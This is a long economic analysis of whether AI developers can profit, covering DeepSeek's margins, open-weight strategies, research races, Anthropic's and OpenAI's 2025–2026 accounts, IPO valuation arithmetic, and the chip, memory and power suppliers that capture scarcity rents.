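DeepSeek, which gives its model weights away, reported a theoretical cost-profit ratio of 545% in early 2025. That means $6.45 of revenue for every dollar of chip rental, a gross margin of about 84%. The ratio overstates DeepSeek's actual profit because the company priced every token at R1's full rate, although it gave many away in its free app and discounted others. It also left out the cost of research, training and salaries.

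DeepSeek's margin has probably shrunk since. In May 2026 the company cut the price of V4-Pro by 75%. If V4-Pro had started with R1's theoretical markup, the cut would have left its price at about 1.6 times the cost of renting the chips. An industry insider quoted in Global Times' *Global AI token prices plunge as technology improves* (2026) said that DeepSeek's prices were approaching the cost of electricity alone, which would mean it was recovering little or nothing of what it paid for its chips. This is weak evidence, because the insider is anonymous and Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper.

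The Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax had to publish full accounts when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. According to their prospectuses, Zhipu had revenue of about 312 million yuan in 2024 and spent about 2.2 billion yuan, seven times as much, on research and development, while MiniMax had revenue of about $53 million in the first nine months of 2025 and spent about $180 million on research. Neither company relied mainly on token sales, since most of Zhipu's revenue came from installing models on customers' own computers and most of MiniMax's came from consumer apps. These figures predate the surge in open-weight use in 2026. Closed developers have also lost money while growing, so openness did not necessarily cause these losses.

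Both companies face competition in selling their own models. Global Times reported that Tencent's cloud service halved its price for MiniMax-M3 in June 2026. MiniMax had to match that price or persuade customers that its own service was worth more.

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, offer a theory of why a developer might still choose openness. In their model, a developer sets a fee and decides how much to disclose. Another company builds an application on the developer's model, and a rival developer arrives later. Disclosure makes the first model easier to adapt, so the application company uses it more and gains experience with it. But disclosure also makes the rival's model easier to adopt. The developer's best strategy depends on how strongly that experience ties the application company to the first model:

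- If the tie is weak, the developer discloses everything, charges a high fee and accepts that the customer will leave (*Harvest*).
- If it is stronger, the developer keeps the high fee but discloses less, to make leaving harder (*Defend*).
- If it is very strong, the developer charges a low fee and discloses more, though not everything, because experience will keep the customer (*Dominate*).

Xu and colleagues assume that the developer collects a fee whenever the application company uses its model. That assumption often fails when the weights can be downloaded, because customers can pay another provider or run the model themselves. The theory therefore fits partial disclosure better than full release. Alibaba partly avoids this problem by charging customers to run its open-weight Qwen models in its cloud, where it competes on service.

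A company may also give a model away because it sells something that cheap models make more valuable. Nvidia, which offers its Nemotron models free, sells chips, and Amazon and Alibaba rent out computers. In the invented accounts near the start, serving customers at $5 an hour took $200 million of compute a year. If a free model cut the price to $2.50 and customers bought three times as many hours, spending on compute would rise to $600 million, and the chip supplier could afford to fund many free models.

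These motives can change. Meta released the weights of its Llama models through 2025, but in April 2026 it introduced Muse Spark without downloadable weights. Llama had by then lost most of its following, and by August it accounted for less than 1% of usage on routing services, according to Fortune. OpenAI moved partly in the other direction in August 2025, when it released the weights of its gpt-oss models but kept its best models closed.

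Meta's retreat helps closed developers only to a limited extent, because a single developer willing to publish a strong model is enough to keep many providers competing. However, that developer must keep paying for new models. Published weights will remain online whatever their makers decide, but as they age, they hold down the price of a shrinking share of the work.

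## What the leading developers earn, and what staying ahead costs them

The second premise, that several rivals sell close substitutes, is false while one developer has a *temporary lead*, meaning that no rival offers a model customers consider as good. For customers who can use the improvement, even a very cheap model from last quarter is a poor substitute for a better one released this week. But leads end, and getting the next one takes a great deal of research, so the leading developers' profits depend on what they earn while they are ahead and what they spend to get ahead again.

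### How a lead supports a markup

Suppose the developer of the second-best model has cut its price as far as it can, to its running cost of $2 per hour of AI work. The leader's model makes fewer mistakes, which saves a customer $3 per hour of work, so the leader can still charge that customer up to $5. If the leader's running cost is also $2, its markup (price divided by running cost) can be as high as 2.5.

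That margin comes entirely from the difference in quality. If the rival improves its model and the leader's advantage shrinks to $1 an hour, the leader can charge at most $3. If the advantage disappears, the price falls to $2, as in Bertrand's model.

Customers who gain less than $3 from fewer mistakes won't pay $5, so a leader has reason to sell several models at different prices. OpenAI and Anthropic did this in September 2026, releasing cheaper models without cutting the prices of their most expensive ones.

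### How a race can use up the profit

Suppose two developers take turns in the lead over a 12-month cycle. Each releases one model per cycle, which costs $6 billion to develop and earns $1.5 billion of gross profit a month for the six months it leads. Each developer therefore earns $9 billion per cycle and has $3 billion left after paying for its next model.

Now suppose an extra $2 billion of research would keep a developer ahead for two more months of the cycle, and its rival ahead for two fewer.

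| One developer spends | Its rival spends | Its lead | Its gross profit | Left after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $6 billion | $6 billion | 6 months | $9 billion | $3 billion |
| $8 billion | $6 billion | 8 months | $12 billion | $4 billion |
| $6 billion | $8 billion | 4 months | $6 billion | $0 |
| $8 billion | $8 billion | 6 months | $9 billion | $1 billion |

Each developer makes more profit by spending $8 billion on research, whatever the other does. Both therefore spend $8 billion and keep $1 billion each, when they could have kept $3 billion each if both had spent less. Neither has cut its price, and their gross margins are as high as before. The extra research gives customers better models, but the developers have lost two-thirds of their profit.

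If another $2 billion bought two more months on the same terms, both developers would spend $10 billion and lose $1 billion on every model until one of them gave up. But each extra month of lead probably costs more than the one before, which would end the race earlier.

The economist Gordon Tullock built a simple model of contests in which each contestant's chance of winning equals its share of total spending. With n equal contestants, total spending comes to (n − 1)/n of the prize. Two developers would together spend half of what the lead is worth, three would spend two-thirds and four would spend three-quarters. The winner in Tullock's model takes everything, but a developer in second place can still sell plenty of AI work. Developers would therefore spend less than if the winner took everything, because they are competing only for the extra income from being first.

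Competition can erode an AI developer's profits in two ways. Price competition shrinks its gross margin. A research race leaves the gross margin unchanged, but the developer spends the gross profit on research. The developer's accounts can help distinguish the two.

### Anthropic's accounts

On 26 October 2026, Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public, and a week later it added its third-quarter results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports the company's revenue and operating results, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra, gives its spending on compute. The table combines these figures, in billions of dollars. The first-quarter figures are the half-year totals minus the second-quarter figures.

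| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | −3.4 | −5.6 | −9.9 |
| All other operating costs | −3.0 | −5.0 | −7.7 |
| Operating result | −1.7 | 1.0 | −0.6 |
| Revenue ÷ compute | 1.4 | 2.08 | 1.72 |

Anthropic made its first operating profit, $974 million, in the second quarter, according to *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). A loss of $567 million followed. Anthropic attributed the loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs more than compute under long contracts, and to $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations.

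The donation charges used no cash and were unrelated to selling AI work. Without them, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion, or 8% of revenue. Anthropic prefers an adjusted margin that also excludes stock-based pay. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that this margin fell from 19% to 15%. But the adjusted margin overstates the company's profitability. Stock-based pay is a real cost of doing research, because employees would want more cash if they received no shares.

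By either measure, Anthropic's sales roughly covered the cost of both running its current models and researching its next ones. If competition had already pushed its prices down to the cost of running its models, the company would have had no money left for research.

### Why revenue over compute is not a gross margin

Anthropic calls the ratio in the last row of the table "compute efficiency". Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, notes that it was only 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025. If a dollar of compute goes with $1.72 of revenue, compute takes 58% of revenue, but the remaining 42% is not necessarily the gross margin.

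Gross margin subtracts only the direct cost of serving customers, but Anthropic also uses its compute to train models and run experiments. Its actual gross margin therefore depends on how much of its $9.9 billion of compute went to serving customers.

| Share of third-quarter compute that served customers | Cost of serving customers | Research compute | Gross margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $3.9 billion | $5.9 billion | 77% |
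| 60% | $5.9 billion | $3.9 billion | 65% |
| 80% | $7.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 53% |
| 100% | $9.9 billion | $0 | 42% |

These margins would be somewhat lower after other direct costs, such as customer support. Dylan Patel's five-to-one ratio of revenue to inference capacity implies a margin of 80%. The whole company could have had that margin only if about a third of its compute, at most, served customers.

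The fall from 2.08 to 1.72 is just as ambiguous, because the ratio drops if the company charges less, pays more for chips, or does more research. Only the first would mean that competition was lowering its markup.

Anthropic estimated that cheaper new model versions and contract discounts lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Adding that back would raise the ratio only to 1.78, so price cuts explain about a sixth of the fall. The estimate excludes the extra use that lower prices brought in, and it may also miss customers who switched to a cheaper Anthropic model. Still, more expensive chips and additional research probably lowered the ratio more than price cuts did.

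### A net loss made of paper

Anthropic's net loss for the third quarter was $23.3 billion, about 40 times its operating loss. About $21.9 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing. A *convertible note* is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $1 billion this way and the share price then triples. The investor can now claim shares worth $3 billion, so the company records a bigger debt and a $2 billion loss, even though it hasn't paid out any cash.

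The loss is large because investors came to value Anthropic more highly. It matters to the other shareholders, who will own a smaller part of the company once the notes become shares, but it doesn't show whether selling AI work is profitable. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calls the company profitable and points to its cash flow. According to Sacra, Anthropic's operations generated $6.6 billion of cash in the first nine months of 2026, after using $2 billion in the same period of 2025. Cash flow is a generous measure, though, because it leaves out stock-based pay.

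### Sales follow the better model

Anthropic's revenue grew by 144% in the second quarter and 47% in the third. Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to its competitors'. Users disliked several versions of Opus and were impressed by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's revenue grew by nearly 50% in the third quarter after a period of slower growth, helped by demand for its newer models, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*.

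Astra can't explain much of this, because it came out on 3 September, with less than four weeks of the quarter left. The GPT-5.6 models, released in late June, are a more likely cause. Mowshowitz also mentions claims that customers use less AI in summer, though OpenAI's growth makes that a weak explanation. Sacra reports that many companies use both developers and shift work between them as new releases change which model is best for a task. A developer's revenue can therefore rise or fall quickly as it gains or loses the lead.

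### OpenAI's accounts

OpenAI has not published its accounts, but audited figures for 2024 and 2025 leaked in June 2026. Zitron's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* lists them line by line. Unlike the figures available for Anthropic, they separate the cost of revenue from research spending. The amounts are in billions of dollars.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
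| Revenue | 3.70 | 13.07 |
| Cost of revenue | −2.65 | −7.50 |
| Gross profit | 1.05 | 5.57 |
| Research and development | −7.81 | −19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | −1.11 | −5.73 |
| General and administrative | −0.91 | −1.57 |
| Operating loss | −8.78 | −20.92 |

OpenAI's gross margin rose from 28% to 43%, so price competition was not yet reducing it. Most of the company's losses came from research, on which it spent 7.4 times its gross profit in 2024 and 3.4 times in 2025. Although that ratio fell, the gap between research spending and gross profit doubled from $6.8 billion to $13.6 billion.

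The 43% gross margin may be too high. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, and OpenAI seems to count at least some of the cost of serving them as marketing. Counting that spending as a cost of revenue instead would lower the gross margin without changing the operating loss.

As at Anthropic, revaluation makes OpenAI's net result hard to interpret. OpenAI recorded a $41.55 billion revaluation charge in 2025, the year it became a for-profit company. It reported a net loss of $38.53 billion after assigning part of the loss to other owners.

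OpenAI had an operating loss of $10.1 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $10.9 billion in the third, according to Landymore's *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, so OpenAI lost $1.09 for every dollar of revenue, down from about $1.50 the quarter before. These losses exclude stock-based pay, which was another $2.6 billion in the third quarter according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), a Chinese summary of the *Wall Street Journal*'s report.

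Excluding stock-based pay, Anthropic had a 15% margin in the third quarter, while OpenAI spent more than two dollars for each dollar of revenue. The two companies sell similar models at similar prices, so prices alone can't explain the gap. OpenAI serves far more free users, and it may also be doing more research per dollar of revenue.

### Did GPT-5 pay for itself?

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both suggested that each model earns back its own development cost and that their companies lose money only because the next model costs so much more. In January 2026 three researchers, two of them at Epoch AI, tested this claim on GPT-5 in *Can AI companies become profitable?* (Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho, 2026). They looked at OpenAI's sales from the model's launch on 7 August 2025 until GPT-5.2 replaced it on 11 December.

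 They published the study with Exponential View, a technology newsletter, and revised its figures in March.

OpenAI's costs are not public model by model, so the study counts everything the company sold in those four months:

- revenue of about $6 billion
- about $4 billion for inference, including free users
- about $1 billion for the staff who ran and sold the products
- about $0.5 billion for sales and marketing
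- about $0.2 billion for legal, office and administrative costs

Subtracting only the cost of inference leaves a gross profit of about $2 billion, a margin of roughly 30%. Subtracting the other costs too, except research, leaves a profit of about zero.

To estimate GPT-5's development cost, Sevilla and colleagues assumed that work on it began after OpenAI released an earlier model, o3, in April 2025. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research between then and August. GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship for four months and earned $2 billion of gross profit in that time, or $0.5 billion a month. At that rate it would have needed ten months to recover the research spending, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it within three.

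The $5 billion for research is the weakest number in the study, as its authors acknowledge. It includes some research that went into other models or will help future ones, but omits research from before April that GPT-5 drew on. The study put OpenAI's 2025 research spending at $15 billion, and the leaked accounts later showed $19.18 billion, so the shortfall may have been larger than the study estimated. The conclusion that GPT-5 did not earn back its development cost while it was OpenAI's flagship looks sound. But GPT-5 is one model from one company, and Anthropic's results in 2026 were much better.

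### Growing pains or a permanent cost?

The blog post *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes an example Amodei used to explain his view. A company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. That year the company also spends $1 billion training the next model. The first model has brought in twice what it cost to train, but the company loses $800 million in 2024.

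A formula shows when the losses would end. Let C be the cost of the current model, m the gross profit it earns for each dollar of that cost, and g the cost of the next model divided by the cost of this one. The company's result for the year is

(m − g) × C

In Amodei's example, each model earns twice what it cost to train, but the next model costs ten times as much, so the company loses eight times the cost of its current model. If training costs stopped growing, the company would make a profit each year equal to the cost of one model. On this reading, the business is healthy and its losses come from the rapid growth in training costs.

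The example treats all $200 million of revenue as gross profit. If serving customers took half of it, m would be 1, and the model would only just pay for itself. According to OpenAI's accounts, its gross profit in 2025 was 71% of its research spending in 2024, so a rough estimate of m is 0.7 if a year's research earns money only in the following year. It would be higher if that research kept earning money for longer.

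Anthropic's second quarter is much better evidence for Amodei. A company can make an operating profit while its research is still growing only if m is greater than g, which is more than he claimed. But the timing helped, as revenue grew by 144% that quarter while compute spending grew by only about two-thirds, perhaps because Anthropic could not get more chips that quickly. In the third quarter, compute spending grew by more than three-quarters and revenue by 47%.

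On the pessimistic reading, research is a permanent cost of staying in business, like an airline's fuel. If Dwarkesh Patel was right that a developer would lose its margin soon after it stopped doing research, m would fall along with g.

Even a permanent cost can become small if revenue outgrows it. Sevilla and colleagues note that a developer capturing a share of the value of all human labor could earn far more than it spends on development, even with thin margins. They also warn that research costs might grow as fast as revenue. The race between the two developers gives a reason to expect this. If the market doubled, an extra month in the lead would earn $3 billion instead of $1.5 billion, so both developers would be willing to spend more to get it.

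So a bigger market alone does not end the race. The race ends if extra research stops producing much of a lead, if some competitors drop out, or if customers stay with a developer that has fallen behind. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has held its research spending steady long enough to show what would happen to its sales, so their accounts don't show which reading is right. They do show that in 2025 and 2026 the cost of research threatened the leading developers' profits more than prices close to the cost of running the models did.

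### What a $1.5 trillion valuation requires

Investors have put a price on Anthropic's future profits. On 18 November 2026 the company priced its shares at $83 each, which valued it at $1.5 trillion, according to Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*. A standard formula links a company's value to its profits:

value = next year's profit / (required return − growth rate)

Profit here means what is left for shareholders after tax and all the research needed to stay in business. If investors require a return of 8% a year and profits never grow, Anthropic must earn $120 billion a year to be worth $1.5 trillion.

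| Growth of profits, forever | Profit needed next year at an 8% return | At a 10% return |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $120 billion | $150 billion |
| 3% | $75 billion | $105 billion |
| 5% | $45 billion | $75 billion |

Anthropic will not earn anything close to $120 billion next year. If shareholders get nothing for the first five years, the company must then earn about $176 billion a year to give them the same 8%. Part of the valuation reflects the $132 billion of cash and short-term investments that Anthropic held at the end of September. Subtracting that from the valuation would lower the required earnings from $120 billion to about $109 billion a year.

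Sacra estimates that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of $80 billion by the end of October, which is less than the $120 billion of annual profit investors need. The revenue required to earn that profit depends on the margin that competition leaves. At a net margin of 30%, Anthropic would need $400 billion a year, five times its October rate. At 15% it would need $800 billion, and at 3%, a typical margin for an airline, it would need $4 trillion.

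A valuation is also an average over good and bad outcomes. If investors thought Anthropic had a one-in-three chance of lasting success and would otherwise be worth nothing, they would need to expect $360 billion a year in the successful case. An investor who bought at $83 could therefore believe competition will probably wipe out Anthropic's profits, as long as they also expected enormous profits if it didn't.

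## Compute and energy: who owns the scarce inputs

Anthropic spent $9.9 billion of its $17.0 billion revenue on compute in the third quarter of 2026. Competition among developers does not lower that bill and may raise it, because developers that compete for customers also compete for chips. Some of the profit that developers lose may therefore go to the companies that own the chips, the factories that make them and the power supplies that run them.

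### From farmland to chips

In 1817 the economist David Ricardo explained why landlords gained when a growing population needed more grain. Farmers had to plow poorer land, and the price of grain had to cover the cost of farming it. Grain cost less to grow on fertile land, so farmers bid against each other to rent that land until the landlord received the whole difference in cost. *Scarcity rent* is income that an owner receives because nobody can quickly supply more of what they own.

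AI developers can end up in the same position as Ricardo's farmers. Because copying a model is free, any developer could run its model on every available chip. When chips are scarce, developers with equally good models therefore bid up the rent until it equals everything they could earn from using the chips, as in the earlier example of a chip-hour that rents for $360.

The owner may have to share that rent with its suppliers. It may have bought the chip from Nvidia, which relies on TSMC to manufacture it and on other companies for memory. Any of these suppliers can raise its price if its customers can't buy elsewhere.

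### Margins along the supply chain

The table compares Anthropic's latest quarter with those of three suppliers, in billions of dollars. The figures come from Nvidia, *TSMC, 3분기 순이익 68.7% 증가…6분기 연속 사상 최대* (박, 2026) and *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil* (Nam, 2026).

| Company | Main product | Revenue | Operating profit | Operating margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | AI chips and systems | 115.8 | 77.5 | 67% |
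| TSMC | Chip manufacturing | 46.7 | 27.4 | 59% |
| SK hynix | Memory | 79 | 62.8 | 80% |
| Anthropic | AI models | 17.0 | −0.6 | −3% |

The three suppliers made about $168 billion of operating profit, six times the combined revenue of Anthropic and OpenAI. Some of it came from chips for phones and other products. Most of the rest must have come from companies investing ahead of their AI revenue. Five American technology companies, including Microsoft and Amazon, spent about $586 billion on capital investment over four quarters, according to The Primer Desk. The suppliers' profits therefore depend heavily on what these buyers expect AI to earn later, and could fall quickly if those expectations fell.

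**Nvidia** owns no chip factories, so it can't sell more chips than its suppliers can produce. Its commitments to buy from them have risen from $279 billion to $390 billion, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). Only part of Nvidia's margin comes from scarcity, since its chip designs and software would command a high price even without a shortage.

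Nvidia expects its gross margin to fall from about 75% to 71–72% next quarter. Memory costs may be one reason. Memory prices rose sixfold in a year, according to SemiAnalysis's *AI Value Capture* (Nishball, Patel and Cheang, 2026), and Nvidia's new Rubin systems need much more memory than earlier ones. If memory costs are contributing to the fall, some of Nvidia's rent is moving to the memory makers.

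**TSMC** makes chips for Nvidia and most of its rivals, so buyers who switch brands often still depend on TSMC's limited capacity. Nishball and colleagues expected demand for its 3-nanometer production lines to exceed capacity in the second half of 2026. TSMC decides which customers get the scarce capacity, and it has put AI companies ahead of phone makers, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*. Packaging, which joins processors and memory into one unit, also limits supply. TSMC called its packaging capacity "very tight", and the planned replacement for its current packaging technology is several years from mass production, according to Suzuki Shoten's *Decomposing the AI Value Chain in the Agentic Era*.

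TSMC's gross margin slipped in the third quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributes the dip to growing shipments from the company's new 2-nanometer process, so it was not a sign that the shortage was easing.

**Memory makers** are the closest match to Ricardo's landlords. Their products are much more alike than AI models are, and the industry has a long history of price crashes. Yet SK hynix's operating margin rose from about 47% to 80% in a year, judging by its growth figures. Micron's gross margin rose from 44.7% to 86.8%, according to The Primer Desk. Sellers of nearly interchangeable goods can evidently earn very high margins while none of them has spare capacity.

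SK hynix expects the memory shortage to last through 2030 because advanced processes are getting harder and new plants take a long time to build, according to 杨 (2026), in *SK海力士 2026 财年前三季度报归母净利润 173.68 万亿韩元*. The company benefits if customers believe this forecast, since they are then more willing to sign long contracts. It has signed such contracts with 14 major customers, usually for five years, covering more than half of its capacity for 2027 and 2028. Hsiao (2026), in *SK Hynix's record quarter shows AI demand turning memory into a contracted business*, describes this as a break, for now, with the old cycle of boom and bust. The contracts may soften the next bust, but they can't prevent one if every memory maker overbuilds.

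Most **cloud companies** that rent out chips kept little of the extra income. SemiAnalysis found that by early 2026 customers had taken all the chips available for rent on demand and would not give them back. Even so, Eliahou Ontiveros, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) report in *Anthropic Growth and Bedrock Mix* that most large clouds' operating margins had been flat or falling for several quarters. The exception was Amazon's cloud, AWS, whose margin rose by about 2 percentage points in the first quarter. They attribute the rise mainly to customers using Anthropic's Claude models through Bedrock, the AWS service that sells access to models. The other clouds probably had weaker results because they were paying high prices for new chips while still serving customers on older, cheaper contracts.

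**Power suppliers** control an input that is cheap but hard to replace. A chip that draws 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, uses 12 cents of electricity an hour at 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip earns nothing without power, so a developer would pay several times the normal price to avoid a year's delay. Regulation limits how much of this premium power companies can collect. PJM, the grid operator for 67 million people in the United States, holds auctions to pay power plants for being available when demand peaks. The Primer Desk reports that PJM's auction for 2028–29 ended at the highest price the rules allow.

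Data centers take a year or two to build, but new power supplies may take longer. The largest equipment for power plants and substations is made to order and takes three to six years to arrive. Some developers generate electricity on site to avoid waiting for a grid connection. According to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026), Anthropic plans to do this with natural gas at some facilities, but certain power and data center contracts run for 20 years, and it must pay fuel costs without any cap.

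The owner of a scarce input doesn't always charge as much as it could. Nishball and colleagues argue that TSMC and Nvidia have been underpricing their products. Nvidia's Rubin system costs $38.1 per watt it uses, compared with $37.4 for the previous generation, although it does more than twice as much work per watt. They mention that Nvidia's processors attract antitrust attention, which gives the company a reason to limit its prices. When a supplier holds its price down during a shortage, customers who get an allocation keep part of the rent.

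### Anthropic's expensive summer

Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter of 2026, about half its total compute. It told investors that this cost "significantly more" than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, but it did not give the difference. Even a small difference would have mattered:

- If short-term compute cost 13% more than the same compute on a long contract, the extra cost was about $570 million, as much as the whole operating loss.
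- If it cost 50% more, the extra cost was about $1.7 billion. On long contracts, Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.1 billion.

The $2.0 billion of donation charges would also have been enough to turn a profit into a loss. Both explanations can be right, because removing either cost could have returned the company to profit.

The expensive compute may still have been worth buying. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts the cost of serving customers at $2.4 billion in the first half of the year, when revenue was $16.3 billion. That is nearly $7 of revenue for each dollar spent serving customers, so compute for that purpose would have been profitable at double the usual price. The ratio is uncertain, because Kahn's separate figure for research compute, $9.7 billion, is larger than Anthropic's entire compute bill for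 the period. Anthropic may also have used some of the short-term compute for research, which brings in no revenue until later.

Anthropic's earlier caution helped put it in this position. Amodei had warned that buying too much compute could bankrupt the company. According to Web Directions' *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, a summary of an interview with Dylan Patel, Anthropic committed to less compute than OpenAI did and then had to rely on short-term markets and lower-quality providers.

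A short commitment gives Anthropic only limited protection. In May 2026 it agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for compute until May 2029, but either company can leave with 90 days' notice, according to SpaceX's filing (quoted in Willison 2026). Anthropic can therefore leave if chips get cheaper, but SpaceX can also leave if another customer offers more or if it needs the chips for its own Grok models.

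### Commitments of $895 billion

By the time it published its third-quarter results, Anthropic had signed purchase agreements and leases worth about $895.4 billion, almost all for compute and infrastructure. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) gives the details:

| Part of Anthropic's commitments | Amount |
|---|---|
| Due in the 12 months after September 2026 | $69.8 billion |
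| Due through 2030, including those 12 months | $447.5 billion |
| Due from 2031, mostly by 2045 | about $448 billion |
| Cancellable, or conditional on something that has not happened yet | $213.8 billion of the total |
| Further expected payments with no fixed amount | $150–175 billion on top of the total |

The payments due through 2030 average about $105 billion a year. In October, Anthropic's revenue was running at about $80 billion a year.

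These contracts protect Anthropic against a shortage by locking in a lower price than short-term compute and securing supply from companies that might otherwise keep it for themselves. Anthropic warns in its filing that Amazon, Google and Microsoft compete with it and could put their own compute needs first (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). To depend less on them, Anthropic is leasing chips and dedicated data centers itself, in a program called Anthropic Direct. Nolan reports that the company expects this capacity to replace its expensive short-term compute.

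The same contracts become a burden if compute gets cheap. Suppose a developer has agreed to pay $8 billion a year for chips that bring in $12 billion. Then new data centers open, and competition halves what customers pay for the chips' output. The developer takes in $6 billion and still owes $8 billion, while a rival that rents identical chips at a new price of $4 billion earns a $2 billion profit. Some of Anthropic's contracts are *take-or-pay*, meaning it must pay whether or not it uses the capacity, so shutting down the chips would not reduce those payments.

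Its customers have committed to much less. Kahn reports that many can cut their use or leave with little or no notice. About 80% of revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay for what they use.

A lower price per token hurts a developer if it reduces revenue per chip, but it may simply reflect chips that produce more tokens. 22V Research (2026) expects token prices to keep falling, but also new chips to produce more tokens per watt and developers to use a larger share of their compute for paying customers. A developer stuck with old chips would have to sell at the lower prices without being able to produce the extra tokens.

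Anthropic has reduced this risk by committing to buildings early and to chips later, so that chips arrive when a building is ready. Some of its chip leases also last only five years. But Global Data Center Hub points out that 20-year power contracts will outlast several generations of chips. Anthropic would have to keep paying for that power even if better chips or weaker demand meant it needed less.

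### Does a shortage protect developers?

Nishball and colleagues think developers will keep high margins because customers pay more for the best models and compute is too scarce for any one developer to serve the whole market. A developer whose chips are all in use gains little from taking a rival's customers, as Kreps and Scheinkman's model of limited capacity implies. Nishball and colleagues estimate that Anthropic's gross margin on inference rose from 38% to over 70% in the first months of 2026, while chip rents were rising.

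Lower costs produced most of that increase. Software improvements alone could make an Nvidia B300 chip produce about 14 times as many tokens, and a newer GB300 produced about 17 times as many as an H100 while costing only 70% more to own. If spare chips had been plentiful, competition would probably have pushed Anthropic to pass more of these savings on to customers, so the shortage helps explain why it could keep so much.

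The price war that began in July is evidence against the argument from scarcity, at least for small models. Chips were still scarce when OpenAI cut the price of Luna by 80%. A small model uses little compute, so a developer can serve many more customers without many more chips. The argument is stronger for large frontier models, and OpenAI and Anthropic left the list prices of their most expensive models unchanged.

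A shortage can raise the price of AI work without helping the developers who sell it. Suppose a chip earns $12 an hour when it runs the leading developer's model and $8 when it runs a follower's. The follower can bid up to $8 an hour for an extra chip, and that bid sets the market rent.

| Developer | Revenue per chip-hour | Profit on an old contract at $3 | Profit at the market rent of $8 |
|---|---|---|---|
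| Leader | $12 | $9 | $4 |
| Follower | $8 | $5 | $0 |

The leader keeps $4 an hour because it has a better model, and another $5 if it signed a contract before rents rose. The follower profits only from its old contract, and only until that contract expires. So scarcity helps a developer that secured cheap chips early or earns more from each chip than its rivals, while other developers lose the gain to higher rents.

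*Why compute might get 10x more expensive* adds that expensive compute could increase the leader's advantage. It draws on the Alchian–Allen effect, in which adding the same cost to a good product and a better one makes the better one relatively cheaper. Suppose a task needs an hour of compute on either of two models, and the better model's developer charges a $2 fee on top. If an hour of compute costs $1, using the better model costs three times as much as using the other. If it costs $15, using the better model costs only about 13% more, and a customer already paying that much for compute may accept a higher fee. Companies with little revenue would also struggle to outbid the leaders for chips.

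Narayanan and Kapur call the shortage temporary and do not expect it to let developers raise their margins. They are probably right about the long run, since suppliers with margins of 60–80% have a strong incentive to expand. Better software can also relieve a shortage much sooner than a new factory can, although it makes tokens cheaper, which increases demand. But a shortage of memory or power equipment that lasts until about 2030 would give developers time to release many more models, and some could earn enough in that time to recover their investment or build other advantages.

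### How much revenue the investment needs

Narayanan and Kapur estimate that companies would need $16–32 trillion of revenue a year to recover $4–8 trillion of investment over five years at a net margin of 5%.

Their arithmetic is correct, but it appears to count the investment twice. Net margin is what remains after every cost, including *depreciation*, the yearly charge for buildings and equipment as they wear out or go out of date. If companies write off $4 trillion over five years, they subtract $800 billion a year before they report net profit. The airline margins of 2–4% that Narayanan and Kapur use for comparison are also calculated after subtracting the cost of the planes.

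Suppose instead that power, staff, research and other costs take 45% of revenue and net profit is 5%. The other half has to cover the $800 billion, so revenue must be $1.6 trillion a year.

| Method | Annual revenue needed for $4 trillion | For $8 trillion |
|---|---|---|
| Narayanan and Kapur: repay the investment out of a 5% net margin | $16 trillion | $32 trillion |
| Count the investment as a cost, with a 5% net margin | $1.6 trillion | $3.2 trillion |
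| Count it as a cost, with a 10% yearly return for investors | $1.8 trillion | $3.6 trillion |

The last row assumes that, on average over the five years, investors have yet to recover half their investment. With a net margin of 5%, they would get their money back but earn only about 4% a year on it. Thin margins would therefore mean poor returns, but developers could avoid a loss without collecting a quarter of the world's output.

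Anthropic and OpenAI together had revenue of $27 billion in the third quarter, an annual rate of $108 billion. Even $1.6 trillion is about 15 times that. AI sales would not have to cover the full amount, because some of the new data centers will serve search, advertising and ordinary cloud customers. Buildings and power lines also last much longer than five years.

### Owning chips or renting them

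Google develops frontier models, designs its own AI chips (called TPUs) and runs its own data centers. Designing its own chips lets it avoid Nvidia's markup. At a gross margin of 75%, Nvidia charges about four times what its products cost to make. Google still depends on outside factories and memory makers.

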